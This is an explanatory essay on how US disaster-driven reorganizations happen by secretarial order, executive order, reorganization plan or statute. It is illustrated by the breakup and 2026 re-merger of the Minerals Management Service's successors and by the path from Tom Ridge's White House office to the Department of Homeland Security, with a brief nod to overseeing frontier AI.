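# Executive Orders and Statutes as Routes to Reorganizing Government After a Disaster

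## Four legal ways to reorganize the US government

The United States government often reorganizes itself after a disaster, at widely varying speeds. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, an oil rig drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded. Twenty-nine days later Ken Salazar, the Secretary of the Interior, signed an order breaking up the Minerals Management Service, the agency that regulated offshore drilling, according to the Department of the Interior's *Salazar Divides MMS's Three Conflicting Missions* (2010). President George W. Bush signed the Homeland Security Act on 25 November 2002, 440 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

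Much of that gap comes from the law. Salazar used power he already held to move duties within his own department. Bush wanted to move offices from many departments into a new one, which only Congress could do. His reorganization was also larger. Both counts end at signing, although Interior was still amending Salazar's order in August 2011.

Reorganization covers more than a new organization chart. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Reorganization*, written by the staff who do research for members of Congress, defines it as intended change in the purpose, functions, procedures, assignments or relationships of government organizations. Primary constitutional responsibility for the structure of the executive branch lies with Congress. Presidents and secretaries nonetheless do a good deal of reorganizing on their own signature, and the route they take largely settles what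 a new body can do and how easily the next administration can undo it. A government that wanted to change who oversees frontier AI after a serious incident would face the same choice of routes. (Frontier AI here means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that develop them.)

The head of a department can issue a secretarial order to reassign functions that statute has given to that head. The president can issue an executive order, a formal written directive to the executive branch that rests on the Constitution or on a statute. Under special statutes in force on and off until 1984, the president could also send Congress a reorganization plan, which took effect unless Congress objected. Congress can reorganize the government by passing a statute. The statute that establishes an agency and defines its duties and powers is called the agency's organic statute.

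They differ most over coercive power, the legal power to compel private parties, for example by licensing, inspection, shutdown orders or fines.

| | Secretarial order | Executive order | Reorganization plan | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Head of a department | President | President proposes; Congress could block (from 1984, had to approve) | Both houses and the president, or two-thirds of each house over a veto |
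| Legal basis | Functions vested in the secretary, plus power to delegate | The Constitution, or functions vested in the president | A special enabling act, lapsed since the end of 1984 | Congress's legislative power |
| Time needed | Days to weeks | Days to weeks | Roughly two to three months after submission | Usually a year or more; 11 days in one wartime case |
| New coercive power? | No, only reassignment within the department | No, only delegation of the president's own powers | No, but it could move powers between departments | Yes |
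| New money? | No | No | No | Yes, through an appropriation |
| Binds a successor? | No | No | Yes, once in effect | Yes, until repeal |
| How undone | Another order | Another order | A later plan, or a statute | A statute |

Courts can also halt any of the four, though they have rarely had to rule on reorganizations.

### Orders move power that already exists

An agency can do only what Congress has authorized it to do. The Supreme Court calls agencies "creatures of statute", and the Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025) bases its account of reorganization on that rule. A secretary's power to reorganize a department therefore depends on whom Congress named in the statute. Very often an act gives a duty to "the Secretary" without specifying which office will carry it out. Other acts let the secretary delegate, and a general provision, 5 U.S.C. 301,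 lets every department head make rules for distributing the department's business. Under these provisions, a secretary can create a bureau that appears in no statute, give it duties, and later take them away.

An office created by a secretary's order can receive considerable power. One Secretary of Labor set up an Administrative Review Board and let it make the department's final decisions on whistleblower appeals, and a federal appeals court upheld the arrangement. The current version of Salazar's order, the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management* (2011), gave a new safety bureau authority to inspect, summon witnesses, levy penalties and suspend operations. Salazar could give the bureau these powers only because the Minerals Management Service already held them.

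These reorganizations are just as easy to reverse. A Secretary of Homeland Security moved the Federal Air Marshal Service from one part of the department to another in 2003, and the department moved it back in 2005. The Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, an order that took effect when it was signed on 10 July 2026, reunited two of the bureaus that Salazar had separated. Under its own terms, any conflicting statute or regulation overrides it.

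Both Interior orders rest on Reorganization Plan No. 3 of 1950, which dates from a period when President Harry Truman was using such plans to concentrate authority in department heads. The 29-day order was quick partly because the slow legal work had been done sixty years earlier. In a field where no secretary holds regulatory powers, a secretary can't issue a similar order to reassign them.

A secretary can reorganize only within the department, and even there cannot reassign a function that Congress has given to a particular officer or bureau. The executive branch also generally needs new legislation to shift funds to a different entity if Congress appropriated them to one entity for one function. The Antideficiency Act forbids officials to spend more than Congress has appropriated.

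The president can delegate more widely, but under much the same limits. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch treats as binding on itself, has concluded that a president may not transfer a bureau's statutory duties from one cabinet department to another without an act of Congress. The president can, however, reassign functions that Congress vested in the president personally. Under 3 U.S.C. 301, available on the government's govinfo site, the president can delegate these functions to the head of any department or agency, or to any official whose appointment requires Senate consent. The delegation must be in writing and published in the Federal Register. The president remains responsible for what the delegate does and can revoke the delegation at any time. In June 1951, under an earlier version of the same law, Truman delegated a long list of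 minor duties to the Secretary of the Interior, including approving rules for producing and selling helium.

Presidents can also set up their own offices. *The President's Reorganization Authority*, a legal analysis from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, states that a president may create, reorganize or abolish an office that he established, but may not fundamentally reorganize the executive branch in violation of an act of Congress. Such an office can advise, convene agencies and ask companies for cooperation, but it cannot fine a company that declines unless it holds a delegated power that a statute already provides.

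### When a president acts without Congress

Courts still test disputed presidential actions against an opinion from 1952. During the Korean War, Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over the nation's steel mills to head off a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three. The lasting part of the case is Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, an edited text of which is in Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Jackson sorted presidential actions by their relation to what Congress has done:

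1. **Congress has authorized the action.** The president's authority is then at its greatest, since it combines his own powers with everything Congress can delegate. *Example:* a president regroups agencies for a war under an act that lets him do so by executive order.
2. **Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.** Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the outcome is likely to depend more on events than on legal theory. *Example:* a president sets up a White House office to coordinate policy on a subject that no statute has assigned to anyone.
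3. **The action is incompatible with the will of Congress.** The president's power is then "at its lowest ebb". *Example:* the steel seizure itself, because Congress had already enacted three other procedures and Truman had used none of them.

Jackson himself called the grouping somewhat over-simplified, and its middle category is blurry. He thought that congressional inertia could invite a president to act alone, and he warned that only Congress could keep its power from slipping away. The warning applies fairly strongly after a disaster in a field where Congress has barely legislated, because a president who acts there contradicts no statute and the public expects action. But congressional silence helps a president much more with arranging his own staff than with giving orders to private firms, such as the steel companies that won their case.

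### Reorganization plans, from 1939 to the bill of 2025

For much of the twentieth century, presidents had a power to reorganize the government that was stronger than an ordinary executive order and quicker than a statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Reorganization Authority* (2025) is the main account of it. Congress first granted the power in 1932, at President Herbert Hoover's request, and let him reorganize by executive order unless either house objected within 60 days. Under the Reorganization Act of 1939, the president instead sent Congress a reorganization plan, which took effect unless both houses passed a resolution against it. From 1949, either house could block a plan by voting against it.

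The method worked because a plan under the reorganization acts took effect if Congress did nothing, so its opponents had to assemble a majority, rather than its supporters as in ordinary lawmaking. Presidents submitted more than 100 plans between 1932 and 1980, and most went into effect. Many were small, but others created the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare in 1953, the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970 and the Federal Emergency Management Agency in 1978. Jimmy Carter sent the last plan in 1980, to give the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission more authority after the Three Mile Island accident.

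Congress granted presidents this reorganization authority only for limited periods, and let it lapse from 1935 to 1939, from 1941 to 1945, from 1973 to 1977 and again from early 1981. A president who faced a disaster in 1975 would have lacked it, as a president does now.

Congress also narrowed what a plan could contain. In the version still printed in the US Code, a plan may transfer, consolidate or coordinate agencies and their functions, but it may not create a new department, abolish an independent regulatory agency or end an enforcement function. It also may not let an agency exercise any function that the law does not already expressly authorize. A federal district court upheld the 1977 act as constitutional partly because the president's power under it was "essentially organizational" and did not extend to conferring or abolishing substantive powers. A law that let presidents write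 new regulatory powers into a plan would be harder to defend as constitutional.

The arrangement ended with an immigration case, *INS v. Chadha* (1983). The Supreme Court held that Congress cannot change people's legal rights and duties by a vote of one or both houses without presenting the measure to the president for signature. That ruling made the legislative veto unconstitutional, and the reorganization acts had depended on it as a check. Members of Congress worried that every plan already in force might be challenged, so Congress passed an act ratifying all of them.

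Congress then reversed the default, so that once again nothing changes unless Congress approves a plan. Under a law that President Ronald Reagan signed on 8 November 1984, a plan takes effect only if both houses pass a joint resolution of approval, on a fast timetable, and the president signs it. Reagan had 53 days to submit plans before the authority expired on 31 December, but plans had to reach Congress while it was in session. The Senate had already adjourned and did not meet again until 3 January. No president has ever used the 1984 procedure.

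Attempts to revive it have come from presidents of both parties:

- Reagan asked for renewal in his budgets from 1985. A Senate committee held a hearing, and nothing further happened.
- After the September 11 attacks George W. Bush asked for permanent authority. In 2004 the House passed a version limited mainly to intelligence agencies, and negotiators removed it from the final intelligence act.
- In 2012 Barack Obama asked for two years of authority and proposed to merge six trade and business agencies first. The Senate held one hearing.
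- In 2018 a Senate committee approved a revival with some support from both parties. The full Senate did not take it up.

The current attempt is H.R. 1295, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Reorganizing Government Act of 2025*, and its Senate companion, S. 583. In the House Oversight Committee's *Chairman Comer and Senator Lee Introduce Bill*, the sponsors promise that any plan would get a vote within 90 days and that a Senate minority could not block that vote with a filibuster. The committee approved the House bill by 23 votes to 20 in March 2025 and formally reported it on 27 January 2026. The latest step listed in wtfvote.us' *Reorganizing Government Act of 2025*, a bill-tracking entry, is the bill's placement on the calendar of measures awaiting House action.

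Even if the bill passed tomorrow, it would help a president shrink the government but do little for one who wanted to build something. It would allow plans that abolish departments, independent regulators and enforcement functions, but forbid any plan that causes a net increase in federal workers or spending. It would keep the ban on new functions. It would also keep, in reworded form, the ban on creating a new body outside every existing department and independent agency, which is hard to reconcile with the bill's repeal of the ban on new departments. As drafted, the revived authority would expire on 31 December 2026, less than three months away as of early October.

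### What only a statute can do

An act of Congress can give an agency power over private parties that no official held before, appropriate money to use that power, and move functions across departments. Passing one usually takes a long time. After Deepwater Horizon, the House passed a bill to abolish the Minerals Management Service and replace it with three units, much as Salazar had ordered. The Congressional Research Service's *Reorganization of the Minerals Management Service* dates the House vote to 30 July 2010, 72 days after Salazar signed his order, and the Senate had not yet acted.

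Congress can sometimes pass a reorganization statute quickly. It enacted the First War Powers Act on 18 December 1941, eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and let Franklin Roosevelt transfer and consolidate agencies by executive order for the conduct of the war. Congress probably moved fast for two reasons. First, it could copy the Overman Act of 1918, which had given Woodrow Wilson similar powers in the previous war. Second, the 1941 act let the president decide on the new structure, for war purposes only, and agencies were to return to their old form afterwards. Members therefore did not have to spend months agreeing on who should run what.

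At the 2012 hearing on Obama's proposal, the senior Republican on the committee cited the Department of Homeland Security and the 2004 intelligence reform as proof that Congress could carry out large reorganizations itself. An administration witness replied that the department had come together in response to a crisis, so it was poor evidence that Congress would act in ordinary times. That is a fair point in favor of presidential authority in ordinary times. But it weakens the case for that authority after a disaster, which puts Congress under the pressure he thought was normally missing.

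A statute also partly binds later presidents. In January 1973 Richard Nixon proposed a budget with no money for the Office of Economic Opportunity, an anti-poverty agency that Congress had established, and the agency's head told grant recipients to start winding down. Congress had required the grant programs to run until June 1975 and had funded them to the end of June 1973. A federal court in Washington blocked the closure, holding that a budget request did not entitle an official to end a program that Congress had ordered to continue. The Congressional Research Service describes the case law on this point as limited. One likely reason is that challengers often struggle to show the direct injury courts require to hear a case.

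The ruling protected the agency from being closed while its statutory mandate was in force. It did not require Congress to fund the agency the following year, and it might not have stopped an administration that moved more slowly from leaving posts empty. An agency can lose most of its capacity this way without any change to its organic statute. From here on, "reduction without repeal" means cutting a statutory agency's staff, money or duties by executive action while its organic statute stays in force.

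### Three measures of durability

Because of reduction without repeal, "how long did it last?" can have several correct answers. Durability, the length of time for which a reorganization lasts, needs three separate measurements:

- **Legal existence:** how long the order, plan or statute that established the body stays in force.
- **Function:** how long some part of the government goes on doing the work, under whatever name.
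- **Staff and budget:** how long the people and money stay near the level at which the body began full operation.

Suppose a bridge collapses and Congress responds with an act creating a Bridge Safety Bureau in the Department of Transportation. The act gives the secretary the power to inspect and close bridges, and the secretary delegates it to the bureau, which has 400 staff and $80 million a year. In the bureau's fifth year, a new secretary who thinks it duplicates the work of the highway office redelegates inspections to that office and lets posts fall vacant until the bureau has 30 staff and $6 million a year. In the eighth year, Congress repeals the section that created the bureau but leaves the inspection power with the secretary, so highway engineers are still inspecting bridges and closing unsafe ones in the twelfth year.

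The bureau existed in law for eight years. Its staff and budget lasted only five, falling by more than 90 percent while the statute that established it was still intact. Its function has continued for twelve years so far. In the seventh year, someone checking only the US Code would have thought the agency was healthy, while the payroll alone would have suggested that the reform had failed, even though inspectors were still working on the bridges. These three measures don't show whether those inspectors did the job as well as the original 400.

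## The Minerals Management Service, split by secretarial order in 2010

James Watt, Ronald Reagan's first Secretary of the Interior, created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) by secretarial order on 19 January 1982. He gave it the job of collecting mineral revenue, which three other parts of the department had shared. Congress never gave the service an organic statute, so Secretary Ken Salazar could break it up by secretarial order in 2010. The Department of the Interior's *Secretary's Priority Message* (2010), which Salazar sent to the service's 1,700 employees on the morning of 19 May to tell them about the breakup, opens with the fact that MMS had existed "by virtue of Secretarial Order since 1982".

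### Three jobs under one director

MMS leased tracts of the outer continental shelf, the federally controlled seabed off the coasts, to energy companies. It inspected their rigs and enforced safety and environmental rules. It also collected what mineral producers owed the government, both on land and at sea. According to the Department of the Interior, these collections came to about $13 billion a year, roughly 95 percent of the department's revenue. The agency's budget in 2009 was about $310 million.

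These duties conflicted. More leasing and production brought in more money, but an inspector who suspended work on a platform delayed both production and royalties. Inspectors reported to the same director as the leasing and royalty staff. Safety could suffer even if every employee was honest, because leases and revenue were the easiest successes for a director to report.

In 2008 the department's inspector general reported that some MMS employees had accepted gifts, steered contracts to favored clients, and used drugs and had sex with employees of the firms they regulated. The Associated Press' *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies separated after 2010 Gulf oil* (2026) recounts those findings and adds that, after the spill, lawmakers from both parties accused the agency of lax oversight and cozy ties with industry. The head of MMS resigned in May 2010, after less than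 a year in the job.

### 29 days to sign, 500 days to carry out

Salazar's first organizational step came ten days after the explosion. The Department of the Interior's *Secretary's Orders*, a dated list, includes an order of 30 April 2010 that set up an Outer Continental Shelf Safety Oversight Board. Secretarial Order 3299, the breakup order, followed on 19 May. It assigned the agency's work to three new bodies:

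- The **Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM)** would handle leasing, planning and the evaluation of resources.
- The **Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE)** would inspect, investigate and penalize.
- The **Office of Natural Resources Revenue (ONRR)** would collect and audit royalties.

The amended order, the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, the Bureau of Safety* (2011), cites only "the authority provided by Section 2 of the Reorganization Plan No. 3 of 1950" as its legal basis. That section lets the secretary assign the department's functions to any of its officers or offices. Salazar also revoked the relevant parts of Orders 3071 and 3087, the older secretarial orders on which MMS was based.

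| Date | Days since the explosion | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 30 April 2010 | 10 | Salazar sets up the safety oversight board |
| 19 May 2010 | 29 | Salazar signs Order 3299 |
| 18 June 2010 | 59 | Salazar signs Order 3302, which renames MMS |
| 30 July 2010 | 101 | The House passes a bill to write a split into law |
| 1 October 2010 | 164 | The revenue office becomes separate |
| 19 January 2011 | 274 | Salazar announces how leasing and enforcement will separate |
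| 1 October 2011 | 529 | BOEM and BSEE open |

The department took 500 days to carry out the order after Salazar signed it. The planning ran late almost immediately. Salazar told employees he wanted a schedule within 30 days, but the amended order allowed until 9 July.

Order 3302 renamed MMS the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement (BOEMRE) but changed little else. Salazar swore in Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Justice Department, to run it. The Department of the Interior's *Secretarial Order Begins Reorganization of Former MMS* presented Bromwich as the man who would restructure the agency, but until October 2011 his bureau still both leased the seabed and policed the companies drilling in it. Leasing and enforcement were the last duties to be separated, although separating them mattered most to safety.

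The revenue program was separated first, probably because it was the easiest part to remove. MMS already ran it as a distinct program, and the Department of the Interior's *Reorganization of Title 30, Code of Federal Regulations* describes the change as renaming that program and moving it under a different assistant secretary. Leasing and enforcement shared one body of regulations, so officials had to decide which rules would go to which bureau. On 29 September 2011, two days before the new bureaus opened, the interim bureau, BOEMRE (2011), announced the final rule dividing the regulations. In *The Reorganization of the Former MMS*, BOEMRE also treated it as essential that the change not disrupt leasing and permitting.

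Even then the split was incomplete, because the amended order kept the inspection of offshore wind and other renewable projects out of BSEE until an assistant secretary decided that there was enough activity to justify moving it. The department made that transfer only in 2023, according to Schuler (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*. The same agency therefore handled both leasing and safety for wind farms for more than eleven of the nearly fifteen years that the split lasted.

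The fastest changes in what companies had to do came from other measures, while the reorganization was still mostly a plan. The Department of the Interior's *MMS*, a notice of Bromwich's appointment, lists a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling and a directive to every offshore operator on preventing blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well). The department issued both under regulatory powers it already had.

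### What the order left to Congress

Salazar could give BSEE the power to levy penalties, but he could raise the maximum penalty only to adjust for inflation. Congress sets the maximum in the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act, the main statute on offshore drilling.

Congress also uses annual spending acts to authorize the fees that BSEE charges companies for inspections. The House Appropriations Committee's bill for fiscal year 2027 would provide $35 million from these fees and require BSEE to use at least half of the fees it spends to expand capacity and speed up orderly development of the shelf, including the review of drilling permits. Fees for safety inspections would then help drilling move faster, and a secretary could not cancel that requirement by order.

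Salazar also could not give BSEE's director a secure term. He could have promised one, but the next secretary could have revoked the promise along with the order. A director with a fixed term in statute is much harder to push out for enforcing the rules too strictly. The merged bureau that replaced BOEM and BSEE in July 2026 began with even less security, under an acting head. According to a law firm's summary of the Department of the Interior order that created the bureau, this was Matthew Giacona, already BOEM's acting director. By the time the bureau set a date for its first auction of seabed mining leases, the acting head was Mike Olsen, whom The Maritime Executive's *Trump Administration Sets Date for First Seabed Mining Lease Auction* quotes.

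In January 2011, the presidential commission on the spill recommended an independent safety agency within Interior, led by a director with a fixed term and supported by industry fees. The commission wanted a more durable arrangement than Salazar could provide, and much of it required legislation.

Congress had already had its best chance to legislate with the Consolidated Land, Energy, and Aquatic Resources (CLEAR) Act, which the House passed on 30 July 2010. The bill would have written the agency's three-way split into law, lifted the cap on what companies must pay for the economic damage a spill causes, and charged oil and gas producers new fees. The liability and fee provisions gave senators from oil states reasons to oppose the bill that were unrelated to the reorganization.

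The Senate never voted on the CLEAR Act. Senate leaders postponed their own spill bill in August 2010 because they lacked the votes, and the CLEAR Act lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2011, nine months before BOEM and BSEE opened. Salazar's order may have contributed, because members who wanted MMS abolished could see that it was already being broken up without legislation, so the bill had to win support on its more controversial provisions.

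In 2013 a Republican House passed the Offshore Energy and Jobs Act, sponsored by Doc Hastings of Washington, which would have expanded drilling and written into law a division of the old MMS into separate agencies. The Senate did not pass that bill either. House majorities of both parties had now voted to put a split into statute, each time in a bill that also contained much the other party disliked. If either bill had become law, a later secretary could not have merged the bureaus by order, because a secretary cannot reassign duties that Congress has given to a particular bureau.

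### Whether the split changed enforcement

The commission's report can't settle this because it came out before BSEE existed. It could assess only the old agency and the plan for the new ones. It found that MMS had let revenue take priority over safety and that its staff lacked the training and resources to oversee deepwater drilling. Reorganizing the agency does little to fix the second problem.

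The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2012 that Interior had completed the reorganization but was struggling to hire and train the staff it needed. In February 2016, GAO reported that BSEE, more than four years after it opened, was still investigating accidents under policies written before Deepwater Horizon. The bureau also had no set criteria for choosing among its enforcement tools, such as warnings, fines and shutdown orders. GAO found that a further reorganization inside BSEE had weakened environmental oversight by undoing a change made after the spill.

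GAO's findings show that an enforcement bureau can be formally independent for years without the procedures to use that independence well. An order can separate the inspectors from the leasing staff in a day, but someone still has to write those procedures. Because GAO was auditing management, its findings do not show that drilling was as dangerous in 2016 as in 2010.

Accident records would not isolate the effect of the split either, because Interior brought in stricter rules on well control, blowout preventers and safety management over the same period. Blowouts as large as Deepwater Horizon are also so rare that fifteen years without one is weak evidence that any particular reform worked.

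#### Carrigan's case against the diagnosis

Christopher Carrigan, a political scientist at George Washington University, argued in *Structured to Fail?* (2017) that the conflict among the agency's duties did not cause its failure. He observed that MMS ran revenue collection and offshore regulation as largely separate programs whose staff had little contact, which makes it hard to see how one could have corrupted the other. He attributed the agency's leaning toward production to demand for more domestic energy from Congress, presidents of both parties and much of the public. He thought a regulator with safety as its only mission would have faced the same pressure. Carrigan also warned that dividing related tasks makes them harder to coordinate.

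Carrigan's point about revenue is persuasive. The employees at the center of the 2008 scandal worked in a royalty program near Denver, not in the offshore program. But the inspector general reported in May 2010 that offshore inspectors in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had accepted gifts from a company working offshore. More importantly, the separation Carrigan described does not rule out a conflict of interest within the offshore program, which handled both leasing and enforcement. An official there who had sold a company a lease and hoped it would produce had an obvious reason to want the company's drilling permit approved quickly.

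The argument about political pressure is harder to answer, and the design of Salazar's split partly supports it. BOEM and BSEE had separate directors, but both reported to the Assistant Secretary for Land and Minerals Management. Only the revenue office had a different supervisor. A secretary who wanted faster permits could therefore put pressure on both bureaus through one assistant secretary. The split gave inspectors very little protection from the secretary or the White House, though it probably gave them some from their colleagues.

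### Merged again in July 2026

The Interior Department announced on 3 April 2026 that it would recombine BOEM and BSEE. Secretary Doug Burgum signed Order No. 3451 on 10 July, 98 days later. It merged the two bureaus into the Marine Minerals Administration and revoked Order 3302. Like Watt and Salazar, Burgum acted by secretarial order and cited the 1950 plan, but he also cited the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act.

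Burgum's case was mainly about efficiency. In the order, the Department of the Interior complained of duplicate executives, computer systems and support staff in two bureaus that already shared buildings in New Orleans, Camarillo and Anchorage. Erik Milito, president of the National Ocean Industries Association, which represents offshore companies, argued in Rigzone's *DOI Plans to Merge BSEE, BOEM* that two overlapping agencies administering one statute can produce inconsistencies and delays. His argument is close to Carrigan's warning about coordination, though the companies he represents would benefit from quicker permits.

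Burgum also claimed in the order that reviews of the disaster had found its root causes to be mainly operational failures by companies, not organizational deficiencies in MMS. The presidential commission did trace the blowout to mistakes by BP, which owned the well, and by its contractors Halliburton and Transocean. But the order omits the commission's conclusion that the root causes were systemic, and its warning that such a disaster could well recur unless both industry practice and government policy changed.

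Critics focused on independence. Two days before Burgum signed, four Democrats in Congress wrote to GAO asking it to examine the merger (Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, 2026). They feared that Interior was "collapsing the firewall" between developing offshore resources and overseeing safety, at a time when about 95 percent of offshore production came from deep water. They also pointed to staff losses from the government's 2025 resignation program and to further cuts in the department's budget request. Stevenson (2026) reported in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* that former investigators of offshore regulation also cautioned that the merger could weaken oversight.

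The word "firewall" overstates how separate the two bureaus had been, since both were under one assistant secretary. The concern about staff seems stronger. A merged bureau with enough experienced inspectors might well enforce the rules better than an independent one without them, but the letter describes a merger that coincides with a loss of staff.

The split between leasing and enforcement lasted 14 years and nine months, counted from 1 October 2011. MMS had lasted 28 years under that name. A secretary can undo a secretarial order in a day, but both arrangements survived several changes of party in the White House because no secretary chose to undo them. The split ended under an administration that wanted faster offshore development and saw the second bureau as an obstacle.

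Part of Salazar's reform survives. Burgum left the revenue office outside the merged bureau, under its own assistant secretary, saying this would avoid future conflicts of interest. That office has been separate for more than sixteen years. If Carrigan is right that revenue and safety work barely interacted inside MMS, the surviving separation mattered least, and the merger has reunited the two duties that more plausibly conflict.

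Enforcement also continues. The department counted about 11,980 inspections of oil and gas structures and about 20 of offshore wind facilities in 2025. All the offshore safety regulations adopted since the spill remain in force under the new bureau. Burgum could abolish BSEE with a signature, but repealing a safety rule normally means publishing a proposal, taking public comments and defending the result in court.

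Congress has not yet combined the two bureaus' funding to match the order. The Department of the Interior (2026) requested fiscal 2027 funding for a single Marine Minerals Administration, but the House Appropriations Committee kept separate accounts in the bill it reported on 5 June, with $182.9 million for BOEM and $159.3 million for BSEE before inspection fees. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (2026), neither chamber had passed a full-year Interior bill as of 24 August. Each had passed its own stopgap bill to hold funding at the previous year's levels into December. Unless Congress combines the accounts, the merged bureau will probably have to pay its leasing staff and its inspectors from separate ones.

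The bureau is already working under its new name and completed its first sale of a seabed mining lease in November 2026, according to The Maritime Executive's *Trump Administration Auctions Deep Sea Mining Areas at 20 Cents Per Acre* (2026). Burgum's order gives the director until 10 April 2027 to settle the bureau's final structure, including the lines of authority for safety and environmental enforcement. The director could still keep inspectors and leasing staff under separate chiefs, but the next director could change that.

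## The Department of Homeland Security, from executive order to statute

Salazar could divide the Minerals Management Service on his own because the whole agency belonged to his department. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, no cabinet secretary had the same control over all the agencies that protected the country from terrorism. According to the Department of Homeland Security's history of its own origins, more than 40 federal agencies had some part in this work, with about 2,000 separate appropriations accounts. President George W. Bush first tried to coordinate them from the White House through an executive order, issued 27 days after the attacks. He resisted creating a new department for months, then asked Congress for one and signed it into law 440 days after the attacks.

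Both ideas predated the attacks. In December 2000 a commission under Governor James Gilmore of Virginia recommended a White House office on terrorism with a Senate-confirmed director. Two months later a commission under former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman recommended a National Homeland Security Agency. The Congressional Research Service's *HSA@20 Episode Companion* (2023) lists both proposals, along with a bill by Representative Mac Thornberry to create the Hart-Rudman agency from the Coast Guard, the Customs Service, the Border Patrol, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and several smaller offices. Congress therefore had a bill outlining the department months before most members saw a need for it.

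### Tom Ridge's office in the White House

Bush announced the Office of Homeland Security nine days after the attacks and established it on 8 October. He chose Tom Ridge, the governor of Pennsylvania, to run it, with cabinet rank and an office in the West Wing. *Executive Order 13228* (Bush, 2001) made the office responsible for coordinating the government's efforts to detect, prevent and recover from terrorist attacks, on matters ranging from intelligence priorities to vaccine stockpiles. But under section 7, the order "does not alter the existing authorities" of any department or agency. If a cabinet secretary disagreed with him, Ridge had to persuade the secretary or take the dispute to the president.

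Ridge also had little control over money. He could advise agencies on their budgets and certify to the White House budget director the amounts he thought necessary, but the order attached no consequence to his certification. In *Homeland Security*, a study for the Congressional Research Service, Relyea (2003) found no sign that Ridge ever tried to change an agency's budget. Relyea compared him with the White House drug policy director, who also only coordinates other agencies but has budget powers granted by statute. Agencies in the drug control program need that director's approval before asking Congress to shift more than $5 million.

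Congress could not readily make Ridge testify either. White House staff do not need Senate confirmation, and presidents usually invoke executive privilege when committees want to question them. Ridge refused to testify before Robert Byrd and Ted Stevens, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate Appropriations Committee, first informally and then after written requests in March and April 2002. He also refused Ernest Istook, who chaired the House subcommittee that funded the president's offices. After that refusal put the funding at risk, Ridge offered the subcommittee an informal meeting but still did not agree to testify.

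According to the Wilson Center, administration officials defended this arrangement by arguing that Ridge's authority came from his access to the president, whom he met three or more times a day, and that working from the White House let him bypass bureaucracy. Mitch Daniels, the budget director, warned that if Ridge answered to Congress, "a committee of 535 people" would be running the war on terrorism.

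Ridge did use his access to meet some requests that no powerful agency had much reason to fight. He kept a Coast Guard cutter in New York harbor at the governor's request, and he found money for the Postal Service to buy equipment to irradiate mail after the anthrax letters. In December 2001, his aides proposed combining the agencies that guarded the border, but opponents included five cabinet departments, and the plan stalled. The Pentagon later suspended air patrols over New York City without consulting him. "We don't tell the Office of Homeland Security about recommendations, only about decisions," a Pentagon aide explained, in a remark Relyea quotes from the *New York Times*.

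Bush's executive order gave Ridge's office less power than such an order could have. Franklin Roosevelt also used an executive order in 1943 to create the Office of War Mobilization, and he gave its director, James Byrnes, power to issue directives that agencies had to carry out. Relyea treats that office as the model of a successful coordinator. Byrnes ran it with a small staff, whereas by December 2001 Ridge planned for 186 people, 170 of them on loan from other agencies. Roosevelt had the authority of the First War Powers Act, and Bush had no comparable statute. Still, Bush could probably have told his cabinet to follow Ridge's decisions wherever the law left them discretion, and his order stopped well short of that.

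### Why Congress created the TSA in 69 days

While Ridge was hiring his staff, Congress passed the Aviation and Transportation Security Act, which Bush signed on 19 November 2001, 69 days after the attacks. The act created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) inside the Department of Transportation and gave it a year to put federal employees in charge of screening passengers, a job that airlines had paid contractors to do.

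The new agency needed money to hire tens of thousands of people, a fee on airline tickets to help pay them, and legal authority to take over work done by private companies. Members of Congress knew that only Congress could provide these.

The narrowness of the task also helped. Hijackers had boarded four planes, so members of Congress had a specific failure to address. The act built up one function within one department and took no bureau away from another cabinet secretary, so fewer officials stood to lose from it and fewer congressional committees had jurisdiction to defend. The main dispute was over who should employ the screeners. The Senate voted 100 to 0 on 11 October for federal employees, while the House passed a bill on 1 November that left room for contractors. Both sides already agreed that the government had to take responsibility for screening, so they could compromise on the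 rest. Negotiators settled on a federal workforce, with private screeners at a few trial airports and a chance for other airports to opt out later.

The act also let the head of the TSA set screeners' pay and conditions outside the ordinary civil service rules. Congress accepted this for one new workforce in 2001, but a year later a similar demand covering existing employees from many agencies delayed the creation of the Department of Homeland Security for months.

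### Bush changes his mind

Senators Joseph Lieberman, a Democrat, and Arlen Specter, then a Republican, introduced the first bill to create a department on 11 October 2001, three days after Bush signed his order. Lieberman wanted a cabinet secretary with the rank and power to run homeland security programs directly. The White House opposed him, and the bill made little progress that winter.

| Date | Days since the attacks | Step |
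|---|---|---|
| 8 October 2001 | 27 | Bush establishes the Office of Homeland Security |
| 11 October 2001 | 30 | Lieberman and Specter introduce a department bill |
| 19 November 2001 | 69 | Bush signs the act creating the TSA |
| 6 June 2002 | 268 | Bush proposes a department |
| 26 July 2002 | 318 | The House passes a department bill |
| 19 November 2002 | 434 | The Senate passes a compromise version |
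| 25 November 2002 | 440 | Bush signs the Homeland Security Act |
| 1 March 2003 | 536 | Most of the agencies move into the department |

By the spring of 2002 the White House position was getting harder to maintain. Ridge's refusals to testify had annoyed members of both parties. Daniels told Lieberman's committee on 11 April that the president might eventually want a department after all. On 23 April a secret group made up mainly of Daniels, Ridge, the White House chief of staff and the White House counsel began drafting a plan for one. Lieberman introduced an expanded bill on 2 May, and his committee approved it 7 to 3 on 22 May. Bush announced his own, much larger plan two weeks later.

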